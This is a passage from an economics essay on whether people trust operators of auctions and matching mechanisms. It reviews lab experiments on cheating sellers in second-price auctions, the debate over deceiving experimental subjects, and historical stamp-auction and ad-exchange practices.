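A proof can show that an operator ran the stated calculation on the submitted data, but not that the data came from real people. For example, a chatbot developer that promised to use the median of 1,000 opinions could prove that it had done so even if it had written 600 of them itself. Deposits make fake bids unprofitable for a seller, but they do not show who placed the bids. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that many protocols for secure computation assume that most participants are honest, which is unrealistic online, where an auctioneer can create thousands of false identities. A proof also does not show that the rule is a good one. When the rule is secret, participants know only the properties that the designer chose to prove.

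Most people cannot check the mathematics either. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* compares its protocol to the lock icon in a web browser, which people rely on without understanding encryption because a reputable company wrote the software and independent experts examined it. A similar icon could show that an auction had passed its checks. This is a reasonable argument for how the technology could spread, but participants would then be trusting the software's developers and auditors. The argument also provides no evidence that participants would bid differently.

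The Danish organisers surveyed farmers online after they had bid. Of those who answered, 78 percent agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential, 3 percent disagreed and the rest did not know. Partisia's *World's First Commercial Use of Multi-Party Computation* adds that 86 percent were satisfied with the level of confidentiality, and that the auction ran every year until 2015. Bogetoft and colleagues caution against reading the answers as support for their particular method, since most farmers would not have known what it was.

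Neither the Danish nor the Zama auction had a comparison group that bid without encryption, so neither shows whether encryption made bids more honest. The farmers' answers were about the secrecy of their bids, so they don't show whether the farmers believed that the computers had found the right price.

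## Laboratory tests with operators who can break the rules

Laboratory researchers can let some operators cheat and prevent others from doing so, which creates the comparison group that the Danish and Zama auctions lacked. Dianat and Freer did this with second-price auctions at the University of East Anglia, in what they call the first direct test of how an auction's credibility affects bidding. They cite a Connecticut auctioneer who confessed that when an elderly customer mailed in high bids, he charged the customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

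### One seller and two buyers

Each auction in the experiment had one seller and two buyers. The software gave each buyer a private value for the item, a whole number from 0 to 100 tokens, with every number equally likely. The buyers then submitted sealed bids, and the seller kept whatever the winner paid. Twenty tokens were worth £1. People kept the same role for ten rounds, but the software put them into new anonymous groups every round, so no seller could build a reputation.

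The main experiment had 285 participants, and each took part in only one version of the auction. In two versions, an ordinary first-price auction and an honest second-price auction, the software enforced the rule and the seller made no decisions. In the third version, the instructions stated the second-price rule but added that the seller could choose either buyer as the winner and charge any price up to that buyer's bid. Only the winner and the seller saw the price, and neither buyer saw the other's bid.

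Every version had a human seller who collected the money, even when the software made all the decisions. Buyers might bid differently if they know that someone in the room benefits, a possibility that Bartling and colleagues had studied in an earlier experiment with passive sellers. This can't explain the differences between versions, since the seller was present in all of them. Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions before starting.

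In theory, a seller who can cheat will always charge the full bid, so buyers should bid half their value, as in the first-price version. Dianat and Freer later added a fourth version, with 72 new participants, in which the seller had the same powers but the instructions stated no rule.

| Version | Predicted bid as a share of value | Estimated bid as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, software sets the price | 1.00 | 1.01 |
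| Second-price, seller can cheat | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| No stated rule, seller sets the price | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 |

### How far buyers lowered their bids

Buyers bid less when the seller could cheat. For an item worth 100 tokens, the estimates imply a bid of about 83 instead of 101. But they still bid more than in the first-price auction, and bids in all three main versions differed from one another at the 1 percent significance level. The significance tests allow for similarities among one person's bids but not among people in the same session. Each of the two honest versions ran in only three sessions, so the differences are probably a little less certain than they look.

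The prediction of 0.50 is a poor standard for judging buyers' suspicion, because people also bid too much when nobody could cheat. In the first-price auction, 86 percent of bids were above half the buyer's value, compared with 89 percent when the seller could cheat. For the same reason, solving the shading formula b = v/(1 + a) for a does not show what buyers expected. A bid of 0.83 of value would imply that they expected the seller to take only 20 percent of the gap between the two bids. But the same calculation gives 35 percent for the first-price auction, where the correct figure is 100 percent because everyone knew that the winner would pay their full bid.

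The bids people actually made in the two honest auctions make better end points. On that scale, the possibility of cheating moved buyers about 65 percent of the way from second-price to first-price bidding.

Bidders also made many mistakes in the honest second-price auction, even though the estimate there was 1.01. Only 18 percent of bids exactly matched the buyer's value, while 39 percent were too high and about 42 percent were too low. These low bids occurred when the software set the price, yet someone who found as many in a real auction might take them as evidence of distrust. Comparing the versions is therefore much more informative than counting the low bids in any one of them.

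Buyers who won several times at exactly their own bid could have worked out that sellers were cheating, but their bids hardly changed. In the last five rounds, bids averaged 0.85 of value when the seller could cheat and 0.74 in the first-price auction, while bids in the honest second-price auction rose to 1.10. The effect of possible cheating therefore looks larger in the later rounds mainly because buyers in the honest second-price auction overbid more.

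Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the high bids either. A risk-averse buyer who expects to pay their own bid should bid more to avoid losing the item. Dianat and Freer measured attitudes to risk with a separate investment task and classed 68 percent of buyers as risk-averse. These buyers did not bid significantly differently from the others in any of the three main versions. But a person's measured attitude to risk often changes from one task to another, so this is weak evidence against the explanation.

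### How much sellers took

Sellers gave the item to the higher bidder in 476 of 480 auctions, so they evidently understood the game. The prices they charged varied much more. Dianat and Freer measured overcharging as the amount charged above the lower bid, divided by the gap between the two bids. For example, if the bids were 70 and 40 and the seller charged 61, overcharging was 21/30, or 0.7.

| Type of seller | Number of sellers | Average share taken | Average share when overcharging |
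|---|---|---|---|
| Never overcharged | 3 | 0 | – |
| Sometimes overcharged | 22 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Always overcharged | 23 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All | 48 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Only six sellers took the whole gap between the bids every time. Sellers were about four percentage points more likely to overcharge for every ten additional tokens in the gap. Those who were averse to lying took a share of the gap 33 percentage points smaller than the rest. The experimenters identified them with a separate task, in which they showed each person a number from 1 to 10, asked them to report it, and paid them half the reported number in pounds.

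The average share of 0.60 probably understates how much money buyers lost to cheating. It gives the same weight to an auction with bids of 51 and 50 as to one with bids of 90 and 20, although sellers could take far more in the second and were more likely to try. A seller who charges less than the lower bid when the bids are close can also pull the average down, because the share is then a large negative number.

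As a rough check, if every buyer had bid 83 percent of their value, sellers who always took 60 percent of the gap would have earned about 44 tokens per auction, and sellers who always took all of it would have earned about 55. Sellers actually earned 53, so in money terms they probably took well over 60 percent of what was available.

The shading formula implies that buyers should have moved 75 percent of the way towards first-price bidding if sellers took 60 percent, and about 95 percent of the way if sellers took 90 percent. Buyers actually moved 65 percent of the way, which suggests that they were suspicious, but less than they should have been.

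Sellers as a group benefited from this. Average revenue was 36 tokens in the honest second-price auction, 50 in the first-price auction and 53 when the seller could cheat, although theory predicts 33 in all three. The difference between 50 and 53 was not statistically significant in the last five rounds, so a seller could have earned nearly as much honestly by announcing a first-price auction.

A seller who kept to the second-price rule when cheating was possible did much worse. With bids at 83 percent of value, following the rule would bring in only about 28 tokens on average. Honest sellers lost revenue because bidders suspected them of the cheating that other sellers did, which is the problem Rothkopf and Harstad's model describes.

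The buyer with the higher value won about as often when sellers could cheat (84 percent of the time) as in the honest second-price auction (80 percent) and the first-price auction (82 percent).

### Why most sellers held back

Dianat and Freer propose that so few sellers took everything because people dislike breaking rules. In their model, a seller who overcharges loses a fixed amount of utility for breaking the rule at all, and a further amount that depends on how much of the gap they take.

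Suppose that the fixed cost feels like losing 3 tokens, and that taking a share α of a gap of D tokens feels like losing another (2/3)α²D. The seller's net gain is then

αD − (2/3)α²D − 3.

The best share is three-quarters, which gives a net gain of (3/8)D − 3. This is positive only if the bids are more than 8 tokens apart, so the seller follows the rule and charges 55 when the bids are 60 and 55, but breaks it and charges 50 when they are 60 and 20.

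The model accounts for sellers sometimes following the rule, mostly when they have little to gain by breaking it, and for buyers bidding between the first-price and second-price predictions. But Dianat and Freer had already seen these results when they introduced the model, and goodwill towards the buyers could produce much the same behaviour, because a seller who felt some would also choose a price between the two bids.

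The version without a stated rule separates these explanations. Sellers had exactly the same choices but no rule to break. They overcharged in about 95 percent of auctions, compared with 82 percent when the instructions stated the second-price rule, and the average share they took rose from 0.60 to 0.87. Goodwill alone can't explain this change, since charging less was just as kind to the buyer in both versions.

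Buyers seem to have anticipated the difference. They bid 83 percent of their value when there was a rule that the seller could break, and 75 percent when there was no stated rule. The lower figure was significantly below the higher one and statistically indistinguishable from first-price bidding. The unenforced rule therefore raised bids by nearly a third of the gap between bidding with no rule and bidding in the honest second-price auction.

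The sellers' motive is less clear. They may have been averse to breaking rules, but the instructions may also have suggested a normal price, and some sellers may have started from that figure and added to it. The link with lying in the separate task favours the moral explanation, but a comparison with no rule at all also removes the suggested price, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

The results fit the food-stand experiment by Charness and colleagues. No announced rule barred firms in that experiment from raising the fee after high output, and firms with no competitors nearly always did. The two games differ too much for an exact comparison, but in both, people almost always exploited what they had learned about someone when doing so broke no promise.

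### Checking the operator and understanding the procedure

Dianat and Freer suggest that sellers could reassure bidders by publishing the two highest bids, though they did not test this. With two bidders, the method should work well, because the losing bidder would recognise a false second bid. If there are more bidders, the seller would also have to show who made each bid.

Disclosure helps only if people can use what the operator publishes. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, which developed the theory of checking matches with cutoffs, also includes a laboratory test of whether they can. According to Hakimov, the experiment compared different ways of running applicant-proposing deferred acceptance and measured whether students could verify their own matches from the feedback they received. The paper reports strong support for both cutoffs and one-at-a-time applications.

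That result is about what people can check, which is only one step towards honest reporting. An applicant who can verify a match afterwards may still have doubted the clearinghouse when submitting a ranking, and another may rank honestly without ever intending to check.

The same feedback can also improve results for reasons unrelated to trust. Bó and Hakimov (2016), in *Iterative versus standard deferred acceptance*, compared the usual procedure with one in which students choose in steps and learn after each step whether a college has provisionally accepted them. In one variant, students also saw each college's current cutoff. Both variants produced stable matchings significantly more often than the usual procedure. But Bó and Hakimov varied only the feedback, not the operator's freedom to cheat. Learning that a college is out of reach simplifies a student's choice, whether or not the student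 suspected the operator of cheating. A school district that began showing cutoffs and saw families make better choices therefore could not conclude that they trusted it more.

Misreporting is common in such experiments in any case. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, tested deferred acceptance against two procedures that are not strategy-proof but may give students places they like better. Subjects often misreported under all three, and truth-telling rates did not differ significantly. If people misreport about as often when telling the truth is their best strategy as when it isn't, much of their misreporting probably has little to do with the operator. To measure the effect of distrust, a researcher would have to compare the same procedure with and without an operator who can cheat, as Dianat and Freer did for auctions.

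Freer and colleagues also recruited parents, who make the real decisions about schools, and found that parents and students misreported at similar rates. This helps answer the common objection that students are poor stand-ins for the people who use these systems. But students made significantly more obvious errors, so experiments with students may overstate how often people are simply confused.

### A loophole that everyone knew about

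In the auction experiment, buyers bid less because they knew the seller could cheat. The two second-price versions differed mainly in whether the seller could do so, so comparing them supports a causal claim, which records from real auctions seldom do. Other parts of the design make it hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The stakes were small. Suppose a buyer has a value of 80, the rival bids 83 percent of their own value, and the seller always takes 60 percent of the gap. The buyer's best bid is 50, which gains 24.1 tokens on average. A partly suspicious buyer who bids 66, in line with what buyers did, gains 21.5 tokens, or about 13p less per auction than the best bid. A buyer who trusts the seller and bids the full 80 gains 15.4 tokens, or about 43p less than the best bid. Buyers had little reason to refine their bids further, whereas a company bidding millions might hire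 someone to do so.

The incentive to bid low also weakens as the number of bidders grows, so it is unusually strong with only two buyers. But small auctions are common. Dianat and Freer cite 2013 figures showing that 27 percent of eBay auctions had two bidders and 77 percent had five or fewer.

Bidders could not leave and sellers had no reputation to protect, both of which favour cheating. In the food-stand experiment, firms exploited workers much less often when the workers could choose between two of them. Bidders who could choose their auction might avoid sellers who set their own price, which could eliminate the extra revenue from cheating. Dianat and Freer recommend experiments in which bidders choose whether to enter.

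The buyers also knew exactly what the seller could do, because the instructions explained it and the quiz tested them on it. Real operators announce the rule but don't usually mention how they could break it. Some participants would never think that the operator could cheat, so they would not hedge. Others might suspect an operator who has no way to cheat, and would hedge even in an auction like the honest second-price version.

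## Whether experimental subjects believe the experimenter

An experimenter who tests a mechanism also operates it, and subjects who doubt the announced rule may be responding to a different rule they imagine. In Dianat and Freer's honest second-price auctions, for example, buyers had only the experimenters' word that the software would charge the second-highest bid. Experimental economists try to prevent such doubts with a shared rule against lying to subjects.

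### The ban and its enforcement

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists standard principles for experiments on people, including a ban on deception. The ban covers, for example, paying subjects by a different rule from the one announced and giving them false feedback. Keeping quiet about the hypothesis does not usually count as deception. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods* (2026), traces the norm to early work by Vernon Smith and Charles Plott, when experimenters needed to persuade economic theorists that laboratory tests were clean.

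Journals enforce the ban on deceiving subjects by refusing papers that violate it. *Experimental Economics*, the field's flagship journal, does not consider such studies. Tim Cason, a former editor, told Gneezy half-jokingly that the journal might publish one but would then reject every later paper from the same laboratory.

Laboratories enforce the rule against deception by controlling access to volunteers. The University of California, Berkeley keeps two lists and moves deceived volunteers off the list of people promised honesty, as Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) explain in *To deceive or not to deceive*. The *No deception policy* (2020) of COBE Lab, a Danish laboratory, requires its researchers who need to deceive people to recruit their own participants and say so on the consent form.

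Psychologists follow a looser rule. The American Psychological Association allows deception if no effective alternative is feasible, and requires researchers to explain it to participants afterwards (debriefing). *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a review of 1,130 studies published in a leading social psychology journal between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 75 percent reported some form of deception. Often the lie concerns other players. For *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, researchers told 212 students that they would interact with other people over a network, but their partners were actually a computer script. The researchers wanted every student to meet every combination of partner reputation and behaviour, which real partners might not have produced.

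*Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom* reports a trust game in which the experimenters falsely promised players that their privately stated beliefs would be used when a second player made a choice. The experimenters instead used figures they had set in advance, and neither player learned this during the experiment.

Economists disagree about practices that mislead without an outright lie. Gneezy cites a survey by Charness, Samek and van de Ven, who asked more than 700 experimental economists and 445 students to rate seven practices from 1 (not deceptive at all) to 7. The economists gave their highest rating, 5.3, to passing off actors or scripted computers as ordinary participants, which students rated 4.2. Students gave their highest rating, 4.5, to experiments on people who don't know they are taking part, which economists rated 3.2.

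### Why one researcher's lie may harm others

A researcher who deceives subjects gets the full benefit of the resulting paper, but if the subjects then stop believing instructions, the harm falls mainly on other researchers who recruit them. Economists therefore treat subjects' belief as a public good that every laboratory uses and any laboratory can damage. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, argue that psychologists deceive too often because they weigh their own benefits against harm to others.

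This argument works only if subjects find out about a lie, come to expect lies from other researchers, and behave differently as a result. In psychology, debriefing meets the first condition by telling subjects about the lie. The other two can be tested.

### How doubt distorts a measurement

In a dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Suppose everyone would give $6 out of $20 to a real person, but 30 percent of subjects think the stranger is invented and give nothing. The average gift is then $4.20, and the researcher underestimates how generous people are. Gneezy cites work by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore, who found that very strict anonymity seemed to make subjects doubt that the other person existed, and that this doubt affected what they gave.

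Doubt about a random draw can look like caution. A common test of attitudes to risk, which Jamison and colleagues used, offers ten choices between a safe lottery that pays $11 or $8.80 and a risky one that pays $21.20 or $0.55. Both lotteries have the same chance q of paying their higher prize, which rises from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. The risky lottery pays more on average if

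21.20q + 0.55(1 − q) > 11q + 8.80(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > 0.447. A subject who cares only about average winnings therefore makes four safe choices and switches at 50 percent.

Now suppose this subject believes that the experimenter ignores the draw one time in three and pays the lower prize. They then treat a stated chance of 60 percent as only 40 percent, so they wait until 70 percent to switch and make six safe choices. The researcher would record them as risk-averse. Subjects in the experiment who had not been deceived averaged 6.07 safe choices, so the test alone can't distinguish ordinary caution from this degree of distrust.

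Subjects who doubt they will be paid later can look impatient. A subject who prefers $10 today to $12 next month may dislike waiting, or may think the $12 has only an 80 percent chance of arriving, which would make it worth $9.60 on average.

### Deceiving people on purpose

Jamison and colleagues tested the public-good argument directly by lying to about half their subjects. They invited 261 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, to play a trust game. One player could send up to $20 to a partner, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner returned as much as they liked. In some sessions, people played with each other. In the rest, the experimenters told 129 people that their partner was a person, when it was actually a computer imitating human play. The two groups played much alike, so the deceived subjects apparently didn't notice the lie before the experimenters revealed it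 at the end.

Two to three weeks later, everyone received an invitation from a different researcher, with a $10 bonus for coming.

| Group | Returned, not deceived | Returned, deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% | 51% |
| Women | 66% | 43% |
| Men | 48% | 65% |
| People whose pay came from the final round | 62% | 40% |
| People whose pay came from an earlier round | 57% | 56% |

Gneezy reports that significantly fewer people returned after being deceived, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to settle the question, since the data are consistent with anything from a 19-point fall in the return rate to a 5-point rise. Only the fall among women remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it is hard to interpret because men were more likely to return after being deceived.

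The result for the final round is statistically weaker but more suggestive. The experimenters paid each person for one of four rounds, picked at random, and players usually earned least in the last round. Jamison and colleagues suggest that people who learned of one lie and went home with little money may have suspected that the experimenters had also lied about the random draw and had picked the lowest-paying round on purpose.

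Those who returned played three new games without any deception. Jamison and colleagues expected the deceived subjects to suspect that they were facing a computer again, and so to share and cooperate less. They found no significant difference. In the dictator game, deceived subjects kept an average of $14.92 out of $20, and the others kept $14.58. In the prisoner's dilemma, 68 percent of deceived subjects refused to cooperate, compared with 65 percent of the others.

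The clearest difference came in the risk test, which involved no partner. Nine of the 65 deceived subjects switched inconsistently between the safe and risky lotteries, compared with two of the other 77. Jamison and colleagues think these subjects may have stopped taking the research seriously. But nearly half the original subjects had not come back, so deception may have changed who returned as well as how people behaved. The deceived subjects who answered consistently made slightly fewer safe choices than the undeceived subjects, the opposite of what they would do if they thought the draws were rigged against them.

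### Suspicion without much change in behaviour

*Much Ado About Deception* (Barrera and Simpson, 2012) reports a similar experiment in a social psychology laboratory. Deceived subjects became more likely to believe that researchers use deception, but they did not behave differently in later experiments.

A larger study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch also found no effect on behaviour. According to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, they recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online pools for dictator games and similar tasks, none of which involved deception. People who had been deceived in the past were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people played much like trusting ones. The evidence favoured no effect over some effect by more than 30 to 1. However, Krasnow and colleagues did not assign suspicion at random, and anyone who had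 stopped volunteering after being deceived would have been missing from the sample.

*Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* reports two experiments with over 2,000 people recruited online, who could earn more by lying about a coin flip or a die roll. Misleading them about the purpose of the study did not change how honest they were, even when the researchers deliberately provoked suspicion. Many people consider deception about purpose the mildest kind. It also doesn't involve the payment rule, so a person who doubts a study's purpose can still be sure of what they will earn.

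The strongest evidence that suspicion matters comes from conformity experiments, in which actors give wrong answers to an easy question and the researcher watches whether the real subject goes along. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 studies that compared suspicious and unsuspicious subjects. Suspicious subjects conformed less in ten of them, and there was no significant difference in the other four. Personality may explain part of this, since independent-minded people may be quicker to suspect a trick and slower to follow a group. But subjects who realise that the others are actors also no longer face the group pressure that the experiment is meant to apply.

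Subjects can suspect deception even in a real emergency. Ortmann and Hertwig recount a session in which a participant had an epileptic seizure and three of the five others thought the experimenter had staged it.

There is little evidence on whether one researcher's lies make subjects less likely to believe other researchers. In an experiment by Epley and Huff that Ortmann and Hertwig review, students who learned of a deception expected to be more suspicious in future studies but did not rate psychologists in general as less trustworthy. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* reports that false instructions and false feedback did not reduce participants' trust in researchers, but unprofessional conduct by the experimenter did. Ortmann and Hertwig found little sign that people become suspicious merely from hearing about deception, but they warn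 that recruitment may hide such an effect, because 93 percent of the American psychology departments in one survey drew subjects from introductory courses, where students had not yet learned much about the field's methods.

### Letting subjects check

Experimenters can also reduce how much subjects must take on trust. The simplest method is a public draw, in which a subject rolls a die or pulls a numbered ball from a bag in front of everyone. Jamison and colleagues point out that people underestimate how often a fair coin produces long runs of heads or tails, so subjects who see a truthful sequence only on a screen may suspect it was rigged.

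Letting subjects choose the winning colour protects them against a loaded bag. Suppose an experimenter promises equal numbers of red and blue chips but secretly makes only 30 percent of them red. If red always wins, the subject's chance is 30 percent. If the subject flips a coin to choose a colour after the experimenter has filled the bag, it is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5,

and the same holds for any other mixture. The subject no longer has to believe the promise about the chips, as long as they also draw the chip themselves. Choosing a favourite colour without a coin gives less protection, since an experimenter might guess that most people like blue.

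A sealed envelope works like the cryptographic commitments in sealed-bid auctions. The experimenter writes down which round will count, seals the paper in an envelope, leaves it in plain view and opens it after the last round. This shows that nobody picked the round after seeing what people earned, but not that the choice was random. In the Berkeley trust game, an experimenter who wanted to save money could have written "round four" every time, knowing that people usually earn least at the end. The experimenter can remove this doubt by letting a subject pick one of four envelopes and then opening all four.

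Doubts about partners are harder to remove, because anonymity prevents players from meeting. Experimenters can bring everyone together before sending them to separate rooms, which shows that other people exist but not that the software connects them. They can also admit that some partners are invented. Ortmann and Hertwig describe how Bardsley told subjects that some of the situations they faced would be fictitious, but not which ones. Only one situation was real and affected their earnings, so they did best to treat each one as real. An earlier researcher had lied to subjects to study their reactions to scripted behaviour, but Bardsley could do this without lying.

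### Is the ban worth its cost?

Ortmann and Hertwig would keep the ban on deception. They argue that deception can undermine the experimental control it is supposed to provide, and that a ban leads researchers to invent honest methods such as Bardsley's. Economists also have more to lose than psychologists, since they use the same subjects repeatedly and have a reputation for honesty to protect.

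Critics reply that many subjects don't know about this reputation. In the survey by Charness, Samek and van de Ven, only 27 percent of students on the lists of three economics laboratories knew that their laboratory banned deception, and only 21 percent thought it never deceived anyone. Telling them may not change how they behave. When Krawczyk sent prospective subjects messages meant to reassure them, they reported less mistrust but behaved the same.

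The ban is also harder to maintain online, where the same people take part in economists' and psychologists' studies and may not know which is which. Gneezy therefore proposes keeping the full ban in physical laboratories. Online, Gneezy would still forbid outright lies but allow some misleading statements if the research justified them.

The evidence for the ban on deception is weaker than its near-universal enforcement suggests. Most tests found little change in behaviour, but most also concerned lies about partners or a study's purpose. Research on mechanisms depends most on subjects believing the rule that determines how their choices are paid, and a lie about that rule could do more damage. A strict ban protects that belief and places little burden on this research.

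If a ban on deception succeeds, subjects trust every instruction. Jamison and colleagues point out that if people are often suspicious in ordinary life, such subjects may be poor guides to how they behave there. Experiments in laboratories that don't deceive subjects may therefore understate how much people hedge against a real school district or company breaking its announced rules.

### Telling confusion from disbelief

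Researchers often check that subjects understand the instructions. In *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026), for example, students in Venice had to answer questions correctly before each paid task. But a subject can pass such a quiz by repeating the rule while thinking it is a pretence. If that subject then misreports in a strategy-proof mechanism, a researcher who never asked about belief will probably attribute the misreport to confusion. Misreporting by medical students in an online matching task could likewise reflect either confusion or disbelief.

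Asking subjects about their suspicions helps only a little. The Association for Psychological Science notes that nobody has validated the usual questions, and that asking can make people suspicious. Subjects also conceal what they know. In experiments by Newberry that Ortmann and Hertwig cite, an accomplice told subjects about the study in advance, and between about 30 and 80 percent of them later denied having been told. Paying for accurate answers does not solve the problem, because someone who distrusts the experimenter may also doubt that they will be paid.

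It is still worth checking whether a result depends on the subjects who admit they doubted the experimenter. *Observing others give & take* found that 22 percent of subjects in one experiment with invented players and 23 percent in another suspected some deception, and that excluding them did not change the results.

A better test would vary whether subjects believe the announced rule without varying how well they understand it. Every subject could receive the same explanation, worked examples and quiz, and a random half could also watch a fellow subject check that the software applied the rule. If that half misreported less, distrust would explain at least part of the other half's misreporting. The same comparison would help interpret Dianat and Freer's results. If some buyers doubted the software even in the honest second-price auction, they already bid too low there, and the experiment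 understates how much distrust reduces bids.

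## What auction markets show about distrust of second-price rules

In markets, unlike in experiments, sellers usually choose the auction format, and they can lose money if bidders doubt the rule. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, asked why so few sellers held sealed second-price auctions, although honest bidding is optimal in them and theory predicts the same average revenue as in other standard formats. They suggested that bidders fear the auctioneer will cheat, and that bidders have reasons to hide what an object is worth to them even from an honest auctioneer. They gave more weight to the second explanation.

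### Two fears that lower bids in the same way

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, recognized that an auctioneer could cheat. He conceded that the second-price method might not be "automatically self-policing to quite the same extent" as the first-price method, but expected "no real difficulty". The seller could show the winner the second-highest bid, and a trusted third party could certify the bids so that nobody could add one late. He was more worried about corrupt agents selling for a government or large company. Such an agent and the top bidder could bribe the second-highest bidder to keep quiet, lowering the price to the third-highest bid.

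Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, points out that certifying the bids does not fully prevent cheating by the seller. A seller who can roughly guess the two highest bids can ask an ally to submit a bid between them.

Rothkopf also explains why an honest auctioneer might not be enough. Suppose a government awards a construction contract to the lowest bidder at the second-lowest bid. A company bids its true cost of $100 million, and the next bid is $150 million. The company should make $50 million, but if the government opens the bids publicly, banks, building firms, licensing boards and unions learn that it has $50 million to spare. This resembles the ratchet effect, except that outsiders exploit the information rather than the operator.

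The two fears can affect bids identically. Take two bidders with values evenly spread between 0 and 100 and an honest auctioneer with no reserve price. After the sale, outsiders capture a share k of the gap between the winner's bid b and the price p. A winner with value v then gains

v − p − k(b − p).

A bidder who expected the auctioneer to take the same share of the gap would face the same calculation, so the equilibrium bid is v/(1 + k), the formula derived earlier for a distrusted auctioneer.

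If k is 0.5, the seller loses a third of its average revenue to outsiders. Rothkopf and colleagues also found that bidders pass the whole expected cost on to the seller. An honest seller whom everyone trusts might therefore prefer a first-price auction, which doesn't reveal a gap between the winner's bid and the price. A researcher who saw only the lower bids, or the seller's change of format, could not tell which fear had caused them.

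### A century of stamp auctions

Sealed second-price auctions were more common than economists thought. In *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, Lucking-Reiley (2000) found that American stamp dealers used them as early as 1893, 68 years before Vickrey's article.

Second-price auctions by post grew out of ordinary auctions that accepted mailed bids. In 1878, the New York dealer William P. Brown explained that if two collectors sent bids of 20 and 25 cents, the auctioneers would start at 21 cents and sell to the higher bidder at that price unless someone in the room bid more. In 1893, Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, held a sale entirely by post and charged each winner between 1 and 10 cents more than the second-highest bid. Brown adopted the same method in 1897 and gave the example of a collector who bids $10 when the next-highest bid is $2, and pays $2.10.

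Several early firms started with first-price postal sales and then switched to second-price ones. From the 1930s, most postal stamp sales used the second-price rule. Herbert Trenchard, a collector with nearly 100,000 stamp sale catalogues, estimates that at least several hundred firms had used it by 1961. Distrust alone should have pushed dealers in the other direction. But the second-price rule gave distant collectors roughly the price they would have paid in the room, which may have outweighed their doubts. Licensing laws favoured postal sales, because oral auctions required a licensed auctioneer, but this doesn't explain why dealers chose the second-price rule.

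Some bidders did distrust the dealers. Trenchard told Lucking-Reiley that he sent postal bids only to companies he trusted, and that he bid conservatively. He worried partly that an auctioneer who received a high bid might look at the stamp again, notice what Trenchard had noticed, and withdraw it from the sale.

Collectors could avoid this by paying an agent 1 to 5 percent of the price to bid for them in the room. Agents also gained from higher prices, but much less than auctioneers did. If someone inflated a price by $100, an agent gained $1 to $5, while an auctioneer typically gained about $25 when selling for someone else and the full $100 when selling their own stamps.

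The Connecticut auctioneer whose confession Dianat and Freer cite is Jeff Purser, who ran stamp sales in the 1980s. He told Lucking-Reiley that he had sworn not to handle postal bids the way he had seen other auctioneers do, and that at first he kept his promise to charge winners one increment above the second-highest bid. He overcharged the elderly customer, who trusted the firm, when a bank loan was due the next day.

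Purser's wife Melissa, who ran the business with him, noticed the invoice. She agreed to send it only if their next catalogue announced that the second-price rule applied "unless we need the money". Purser recalculated every invoice from the sale to follow the rule and decided to leave the business.

His confession shows how easily an auctioneer could break the rule, and that someone inside the firm could catch cheating that the customer could not, but it doesn't show how common such cheating was. The customer had bid high because he trusted Purser, so the incident is evidence that an auctioneer was tempted to cheat, but not that bidders lower their bids to protect themselves. Lucking-Reiley infers from the accounts of Purser and Trenchard that fear of cheating makes bids lower than in an auction room, but does not compare bids to measure the difference.

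### Fake bids in the room and automatic bids online

Auctioneers can also cheat in an ascending auction. Lucking-Reiley describes how some invent a rival when only one bidder is left, which is called taking bids "off the chandelier". Akbarpour and Li note that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids to suggest higher demand. They quote a 2000 *New York Times* article that reported bidders couldn't tell which offers were real.

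Bidders have nevertheless kept coming to these auctions. One reason may be that a bidder who knows what a painting is worth to them can bid up to that value whether or not the rival bids are real, without having to work out how far below it to bid. Distrust could therefore be common in auction rooms without affecting bids much. Fake bids do more harm when people judge a painting's worth partly from how much others seem to want it, because they may then bid too much.

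eBay lets people bid without watching the whole auction. Each bidder enters a maximum, and the software raises their bid only as far as it needs to. In 1998, Lucking-Reiley entered $800 for some used software and won it for $550. At the time, eBay published the losing bidders' maximum bids and email addresses, so a suspicious winner could contact the runner-up.

eBay also had less to gain from cheating than a stamp dealer. It knew the winner's maximum but earned 5 percent or less of the price, and it risked losing the trust of hundreds of thousands of customers. The seller, who kept most of the price, couldn't see that maximum. A seller could still bid under a false name, but risked bidding too high and ending up with the item.

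The popularity of eBay does not prove that bidders are willing to reveal their true maximum. Ausubel and Milgrom point out in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that bidders can usually raise the maximum they entered. A cautious bidder can enter a low figure first and decide later whether to go higher.

### Advertising exchanges change their rules

The largest test of the second-price rule came from advertising exchanges, which can auction the advertising space on a web page within milliseconds of someone opening it. In 2014, exchanges for display advertising generally used second-price auctions, and Facebook used a more general version to sell its own advertising space.

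Neither the advertiser nor the website's publisher could see the whole transaction. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 report in Digiday, an advertising trade publication, that some intermediaries raised the minimum price, or floor, after the bids had arrived. Suppose the floor is $2 and the two highest bids are $10 and $4. The winner should pay $4. If the intermediary raises the floor to $9 after seeing the bids, the winner pays $9 and can't tell that the floor changed. The publisher and the advertiser could discover this by comparing their records. The report doesn't establish how many intermediaries raised floors this way.

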